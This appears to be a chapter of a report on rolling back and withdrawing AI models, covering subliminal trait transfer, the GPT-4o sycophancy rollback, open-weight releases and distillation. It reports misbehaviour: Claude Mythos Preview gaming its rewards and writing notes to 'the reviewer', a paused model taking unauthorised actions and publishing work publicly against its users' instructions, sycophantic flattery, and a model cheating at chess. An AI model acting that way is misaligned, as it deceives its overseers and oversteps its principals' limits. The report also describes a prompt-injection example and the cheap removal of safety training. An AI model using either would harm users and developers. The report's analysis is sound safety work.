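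Each of these needs its own repair. Engineers can revert the code, but must keep any good edits colleagues have since built on it. They can restore the old test questions, but must then retest every model that passed the altered version. The dropped experiment is harder to restore, because somebody has to remember why the team dropped it. If the company has already trained a successor on the 5,000 examples, it may have to roll that model back too. At a company where AI writes most of the code, tracing all this would be close to hopeless without a record of which model version produced what.

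OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real, mostly harmless case in which the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI found that training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which model-written answers containing such words became training data for later models.

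OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to discourage these mentions.

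### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but some traits pass from one model to another through data that contains no visible sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in July 2025. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait generates training data, and a "student" model trains on it.

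Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that researchers prompted GPT-4.1, the teacher model, to favor a particular animal or tree and had it generate data containing only numbers. Student models trained on those numbers named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favorite. A misaligned teacher also passed on harmful behavior, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

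The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move its weights toward the other's, whatever the outputs are about. If the starting weights differ, training on the same numbers need not have that effect.

Later work broadly supports this condition but has found exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among those students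 was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and training data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

More data can make up for some of the difference. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed every mention of GPT from the data the model wrote. A Gemma model trained on 100,000 of these examples then ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

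Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared if the system prompt changed between training and testing. It also disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they concluded that it was a fragile side effect of adapters.

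Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) make a strong case against that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. A fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favorite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. A dataset that looks harmless in one training run can therefore pass on a trait in another.

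The traits can also be more serious than a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. Limiting the adapters to certain layers of both models raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%.

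In another of their tests, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on number sequences the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. Students also picked up a habit of cheating at computer chess, trying to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Researchers gave these teacher models strong traits on purpose, so the results don't show how often an accidental flaw would spread this way. But transfer is strongest between models that share a base, and a developer's next model often starts from the same base as the one it has just rolled back. In that case, checking the rolled-back model's data for signs of the flaw is not enough. It is safer to discard everything that model wrote, however harmless it looks, which is possible only if the developer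 has labeled its data by the model that wrote it.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Developers have to keep a checkpoint for longer than it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblin pattern in November 2025 and retired the personality behind it the following March. Under the 30-day storage policy in the earlier example, the old checkpoint would have been deleted long before then.

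The storage a developer needs depends on whether each change builds on the last. A team that fine-tunes 100 separate copies of one 8-billion-weight model can undo any run with a single saved original of 16 gigabytes. If each run builds on the previous one, the team needs a copy from before every run, or 1.6 terabytes in total. Saving the optimizer state too would bring that to about 8 terabytes. This is affordable for a model of that size, but the largest models are many times bigger, so developers have a reason to delete intermediate versions. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, but their model had only 1.6 billion weights.

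Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", and its reasons include research on old models, users' attachment to them and the possible welfare of the models themselves.

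The commitment is useful for rollback, but it doesn't cover the many experimental checkpoints that never reach significant use, and a research agent would change those most often. It also doesn't mention optimizer states, prompts or serving software, without which preserved weights may not behave as they used to.

Preserving a model also costs much less than running it. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. The company has not promised to do the same for every model. A developer that counts on switching back to an old model within an hour needs both the saved weights and the computing capacity to run them.

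Restoring an earlier checkpoint also undoes fixes made to the model since it was saved, such as correcting a security weakness or training the model to stop revealing someone's personal data. The team should therefore keep a list of the fixes made since each checkpoint and test the restored model for the old faults before anyone uses it.

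## Withdrawing a deployed model

Suppose the company offers its tax model as a hosted service, and the model turns out to give bad advice. The weights have never left the company's computers, so engineers can switch every customer back to the old version. The harm from the release depends mostly on how long that takes and on what customers have already done with the advice.

### How engineers switch versions

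People who use a hosted model send text to a model name, and routing software passes it to computers running the version the company has assigned to that name. In April 2025, for example, developers who used the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" always got the newest ChatGPT model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). To release a new version, engineers load its weights onto some of the computers and set the router to send traffic there. To undo the release, they point the router back at the old version.

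Rolling back a deployed model takes seconds if the old version is still running. Otherwise, engineers must reload the old version on a few computers at a time so that the service stays up. If a service runs on 1,000 computers and engineers can reload 50 at a time in 20 minutes, a full rollback takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Keeping the old version loaded on a second set of computers would avoid the wait but double the hardware.

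In a staged rollout, the router first sends a small share of users, perhaps 1%, to the new version, and engineers raise the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. Each user stays with one version, so the team can compare the two groups (an A/B test). Software can also monitor the new version and reverse the release automatically. For example, a team might set the router to return everyone to the old version if more than 1% of requests fail within five minutes.

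Automatic rollback triggers work best for faults that software can measure, such as crashes and slow responses. If the model's answers arrive on time but contain bad advice, a person usually has to notice the problem and order the rollback.

Faults that can be counted, such as failed requests, can be fixed quickly. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change that was live for 55 minutes on July 9, 2025. The change disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, and engineers restored normal service by rolling it back.

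Sometimes a change breaks the tools needed to undo it. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software across all its computers, and its services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. The software had overloaded the systems that engineers use to administer the computers, so they could not simply remove it. DZone's *What We Should Learn From OpenAI's Downtime Incident* lists emergency access that works under heavy load among the company's planned remedies. A staged rollout would also have helped, because most of the computers would still have been running the old software.

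The router, the software that chooses a model for each question, can also be at fault. The day after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had broken for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Changing the model's weights would not have fixed a fault in the router.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

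In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. For each one, researchers test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

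The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weighting of reward signals can be enough to make a model more flattering. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training starts to push the model toward flattery. Reviewers could easily miss this under a rule that approved each adjustment separately.

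Before release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried about the change in tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

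OpenAI decided to launch because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's account, considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI trusted automated tests and A/B results over its testers. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just trained the model to seek.

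The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. They began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

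The prompt edit was quick but only a partial fix. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested at the time that prompting could not easily remove the behavior once fine-tuning had put it into the weights.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Although OpenAI had been able to restore the old model throughout, it concluded that it needed stricter review before release.

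### Calculating harm before reversal

A simple formula gives the harm a bad release does before someone reverses it:

harm before reversal = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to restore)

The sum in brackets is the exposure time. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and a new version causes harm in one of every 10,000, which makes 10,000 harmful conversations a day. If the team takes three days to detect the problem, decides immediately to withdraw the new version and needs one day to restore the old one, the total is 40,000 harmful conversations. Even if restoration were instant, there would be 30,000. Limiting the new version to 1% of users would cut the total from 40,000 to 400.

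For GPT-4o, OpenAI took about two days after the rollout finished to recognize the problem, less than a day to start the rollback, and about a day to complete it. A faster rollback would have reduced exposure, but most of the exposure came before the rollback began.

The formula assumes a constant rate of harm, which is rarely quite right. If engineers move users back at a steady pace over the final day, the average user spends only half of that day on the bad version, and the total falls from 40,000 to 35,000. A prompt edit that lowers the rate of harm before the rollback starts would reduce the total further.

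The figure of 400 depends on a more doubtful assumption, that the team still notices within three days when only 1% of users have the new version. Suppose one in every 100 harmful conversations leads to a complaint, and the team investigates after 300 complaints. With a full release, it receives 100 complaints a day and investigates on the third day. With 1% of users, it receives one complaint a day and investigates after 300 days. By then the new version has caused 30,000 harmful conversations, as many as the full release would have caused in three days.

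A staged rollout therefore needs closer monitoring than a full release. Reading conversations at random isn't enough to catch rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Software can screen far more than that, but someone has to specify which harms to screen for, and nobody had set up a release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

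Time to decide is easier to limit in advance. For example, a company could require staff to pause a model if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This would cause some unnecessary pauses, but it would prevent a long argument while the model keeps running. In the example above, one extra day of discussion would add 10,000 harmful conversations.

### Stopping a model without restoring it

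OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research model's output during training, testing and data processing within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring software sends Control Room the ID of a job that should stop. When that job next requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

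If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the system works again. This is safer than letting the jobs continue, although a fault in Control Room could halt a lot of harmless research.

At the rate in the earlier example, a bad model would cause about four harmful conversations in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene, so they don't include the three days it took to detect the problem. Stopping a model also doesn't restore the previous one. A halted training run leaves the weights altered, along with any files the model changed. If the model served customers, they would get no answers until engineers restored a working version. OpenAI uses separate arrangements to take down models that serve customers.

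A company can often stop a model with less disruption while only its own staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. The model could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. OpenAI paused access after the model took actions that its users had not authorized and that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

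OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It added a monitor that examines the whole task instead of one action at a time and can pause the session for the user to check. Researchers tried out the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

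These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gave no catch rate, and tests based on past incidents may miss new kinds of failure. The pause worked well because few people depended on the model, so OpenAI could spend time repairing it without taking a product away from customers. The same was true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later stopped before release.

### What remains after a withdrawal

Withdrawing a model, like restoring an old prompt, doesn't undo what people have done on its advice. Most users probably can't tell which version gave them a particular answer, so a company that wants to correct bad advice has to identify the affected conversations and contact those users itself.

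Saved memories can also carry a problem into the restored model. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and include them in later conversations, and The Decoder reported that the April update changed when and how GPT-4o did this. If the bad version saved a note that a user "has decided to stop taking medication and wants support", the restored version would treat it as an established fact. To prevent this, engineers would have to find the memories saved while the bad version was in use and review or delete them, and deletion might also remove things users wanted to keep. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general increase.

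Customers' work may also depend on the new version. If a company has rewritten its prompts to suit a new model, they may work badly when the old one returns. Replacing an old version causes the same problem, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period in which organizations can keep using some older models while they adapt their workflows. An emergency rollback leaves no time for such a transition.

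During a test, the model that OpenAI paused had also used a public website to publish a better way to train small language models, although its users had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contribution, but other participants in a public contest had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

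Users can also become attached to a model, which makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period, as Willison (2025) noted. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

Many users were angry, and some canceled their subscriptions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, found people who described the change as the death of a friend. One user had named the chatbot Rui and believed that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. People have become attached to other companies' models too. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions a recent funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

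Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. By August 12 all paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) later said that some users had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company tried to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 some of the same qualities.

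On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but did not say whether this meant all users or only the paying users who could select it. Out of 500 million users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. The withdrawal was only partial, because developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

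*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual rollouts, published retirement dates and a short period in which users can choose either model. These measures make sense when a company replaces a model that works well, but they slow the withdrawal of a harmful one, and each day of overlap prolongs users' exposure to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, user opposition may make it especially hard to withdraw the models that most need to be withdrawn quickly.

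### When going back causes harm

Bringing GPT-4o back also had risks. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it remained OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. The lawsuits don't establish how much harm, if any, resulted from bringing it back. But OpenAI restored a model with a known fault because users missed it, and kept it in ChatGPT for another six months.

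An older version may also lack a security fix. Suppose Monday's update to the tax service closes a weakness that let hidden text in a web page make the model send a customer's files to a stranger, but the update also makes the model worse at pension questions. Restoring Sunday's version improves the pension answers but brings back the weakness, which attackers may have learned about from the announcement of the fix.

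Here it would be better to keep the new version and use the system prompt to tell it to refer pension questions to a human adviser. The engineer could also restore the old version with web browsing switched off. Either choice takes some thought, so a trigger that always restores the previous version automatically would not make it. After each security fix, the team should check whether the previous version is still safe to use, and name another fallback if it isn't.

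Restarting a system after a pause can cause problems too. In one incident at OpenAI, a protective mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and removed many model servers from service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. Before lifting a pause, engineers should either discard the queued changes or recheck them and apply them a few at a time.

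## Released weights and copied capabilities

The company could restore its old model and switch off its service because it controlled the computers that ran them. If the agent's request for a public release means publishing the tax model's weights, the company gives up that control. If the company sells access instead, it keeps the weights in-house, but customers can still copy much of what the model can do by saving its answers.

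### Why nobody can recall released weights

If the tax model takes up 16 gigabytes, anyone with a 100-megabit home connection can download it in about 21 minutes. Suppose 500 people do so in the first six hours, and then someone discovers that the model readily helps users forge receipts. The company can delete its download page in a minute, but the 500 copies remain, and their owners can pass them on.

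An open-weight release fails two of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, because the company can't write to other people's disks, and giving other people the model is the purpose of the release. The company can reverse the release only before someone first downloads the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a model once the public can download it. Repairs are also harder, because a company can fix a hosted model for everyone at once but can't make people who downloaded the weights install an update.

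Users also fine-tune the models they download, compress them to run on smaller computers or merge them with other models, and many publish the results. These derivatives have different weights, so a search for the original file's hash won't find them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that the developer also can no longer see who is using the model and for what. In the earlier formula for harm before reversal, the time to restore has no limit. The harm ends only when people stop using the model, perhaps because they prefer a newer one.

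### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and theft

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people downloading a file pass pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Within weeks, volunteers had written software that ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop.

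Microsoft researchers deliberately published the weights of the company's WizardLM-2 models in April 2024, then withdrew them about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the models and soon reposted them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The license allowed this, and commercial services began offering the models too. Microsoft could still run the missing test, but it could no longer keep the models from the public if they failed. A reviewer with a checklist would probably have caught the omission before release.

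Thieves could also make weights public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as released ones, possibly without the precautions a developer takes before a planned release. Rollback makes security harder, because a company must also guard every checkpoint it keeps for undoing changes.

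### Licenses, takedowns and built-in safeguards

A license can forbid harmful uses, and companies with a reputation to protect will mostly obey it. It gives the developer grounds to sue but no way to remove a copy. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when people modify it and upload the result. It is still unclear who is legally responsible when someone alters a model to do harm.

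The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removing a model from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual users, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the risks of released models spread internationally, but a court order to remove a model in one country may have no force over a host in another.

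Developers can also try to build safeguards into the weights. Late in training, most models learn to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can cheaply remove this behavior. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments that did this, including one that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. Separate filters that screen prompts and answers are weaker still, because anyone running the model can leave them out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) nevertheless finds them useful against accidents and unskilled misuse.

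As described earlier, knowledge removed by unlearning tends to return with more training. A better approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since further training can't restore knowledge the model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering is ten times as effective as later defenses at preventing harmful fine-tuning, but may also remove some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues are more optimistic about this side effect, citing studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. They also point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model look it up. Developers have to filter before training, so filtering can't repair a model that is already public.

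Before a release, developers can at least test what a hostile user could do with the weights. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such a test is much more informative than testing only the version the company intends to publish. But it can't cover better fine-tuning methods invented later, when the weights will still be available.

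### Copying a model through its interface

Suppose the company keeps the tax model's weights private and sells access instead. A competitor could open accounts, send the model thousands of tax questions, save the answers and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The competitor gets new weights that reproduce some of the tax model's abilities, even though it never had the original weights.

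Developers disclosed several large campaigns of this kind in 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Besides collecting answers to train on, the three developers could use Claude to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had it grade answers.

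In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000, and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, puts it at more than 25,000. Either way, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might, so a company is unlikely to catch such a campaign by checking accounts one at a time.

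According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed a higher total to Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two totals might count some exchanges twice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's most capable.

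These figures come from a company that competes with the developers it accuses, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability anyone gained. Anthropic says its rivals' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but it gives no measurement to support this.

Withdrawing the original model would stop distillers from collecting more answers from it, but it would also cut off honest customers. Something similar happened in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for less than three weeks. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models.

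Withdrawal would not affect the answers that distillers had already saved or the models they had trained on them. If a distiller published its own weights, nobody could recall the copied abilities. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Withdrawing only one version would not help much either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

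Banning accounts is less drastic, but the distillers can open new ones. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some of the training data also comes from people who have no interest in distillation. Uren describes resellers who offer students, programmers and hobbyists in China cheap access to American models, then sell logs of their conversations to model developers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying these logs harder to stop than direct attacks.

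The law offers limited help. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that trade secret claims are weak because a model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. The claims would be stronger if distillers had obtained something the company keeps private, such as the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company withholds from users by manipulating exchanges with its models. Even if OpenAI sued and won, it would be hard to prove that the other side had deleted every model trained on that reasoning.

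### Knowledge that outlives the model

A model can also produce a discovery that people can use without the model. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a file and that nobody has altered it. Its designers hoped it would stay secure even against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

HAWK's security depended on hiding the structure of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in this lattice would make the secret key much easier to recover, but they did not show how to find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry, working mostly on its own for about 60 hours at a cost of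 roughly $100,000.

The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version intended as a practice target, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack, but their safety margin was much smaller than their designers had claimed.

Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. Doubling the size of HAWK's parameters could have compensated for the attack, but would have made the scheme uncompetitive.

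Deleting every copy of Mythos Preview after the attack was published would not have made HAWK safer, because the mathematics was in a public paper and the accompanying code could break HAWK-256 in under four hours on a large server. Deleting the model before it found the attack might not have helped for long. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said several earlier attacks had come very close.

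Publishing this attack did little damage because nobody had deployed HAWK, and it probably prevented harm by exposing the weakness early. Anthropic had told the designers in June, which gave them time to check the result in private. The decision to publish was therefore separate from the decision to run the model, and after publication nobody could contain the knowledge. A customer using a publicly hosted model might make such a discovery and publish it the same afternoon, and the developer would have no say.

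### The case for open release

Nobody can recall released weights, but advocates of open release can count this partly as a benefit because it may make it easier for users to undo their own changes. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer retires it, which GPT-4o's admirers could not do. A hospital that has built software around one version can return to that version whenever an update causes trouble.

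Outsiders can also study the weights directly, which some safety research requires, and they may find flaws that the developer missed. Anyone can repair the model or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. Users can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to send sensitive data elsewhere. Security teams can use it to look for weaknesses in their own software without depending on a few large providers.

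Advocates also argue that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do, which researchers call its marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk. In 2024, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if their capabilities grew.

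Those capabilities have grown considerably since then, but so has the range of models people can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. So keeping a model closed may delay the spread of its abilities by only months, though software companies could use those months to fix the weaknesses such a model would find.

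Marginal risk can also be misleading, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 2%, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise it by about 22%.

The argument from marginal risk is convincing for the tiny tutorial model and for most models that are well behind the leaders. It is much weaker for a model that can do something dangerous no public model can do, since a developer that underestimates the risk cannot correct the mistake. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those far behind. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of release.

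### What a developer can withdraw at each grade of access

A developer can choose among several levels of openness between keeping a model secret and publishing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes choosing each model's level based on a rigorous risk assessment. The table shows what the developer could still take back at each level.

| Who has access | What the developer can withdraw | What it cannot withdraw |
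|---|---|---|
| Selected staff | Their access and all copies of the weights, unless someone has leaked one | Discoveries and other work that staff have already shared outside |
| Approved outside users of a hosted model | Access for one user or for all | Saved answers, although the developer knows whom to ask to delete them |
| The public, through a hosted model | Access for everyone, and faulty versions of the model | Saved answers, models trained on them, and published discoveries |
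| Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model | Access, and the customers' versions stored on the developer's computers | The same, including answers from versions with weakened safeguards |
| Approved recipients of the weights | Future updates and the legal right to use the model | Any copy a recipient secretly keeps or leaks |
| Anyone who downloads public weights | The official download page and some copies on hosting sites | All other copies, and the models people have built from them |

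A developer can open up access at any time, but restricting it again recovers only what the middle column lists, so it makes sense to start with the most restricted access that will reveal the problems that worry the developer. Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then opened hosted access to more users. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found a serious danger, Z.AI could have ended their access and kept the weights private.

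## Effects on outside systems during training and testing

A company seems able to undo anything that goes wrong before it releases a model. No customer has acted on the model's answers and nobody outside the company has the weights, so the company can delete a bad model and return to the last checkpoint.

Rolling back training sometimes works. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, had found ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task had never mentioned one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company rolled back three days of training, changed the training tasks, and resumed from a checkpoint that predated these behaviors.

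A model that can run code and reach a network may change something on another organization's computers. Deleting the model does not undo that change. Several companies discovered in 2026 that their models had done this before release, in most cases during safety tests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

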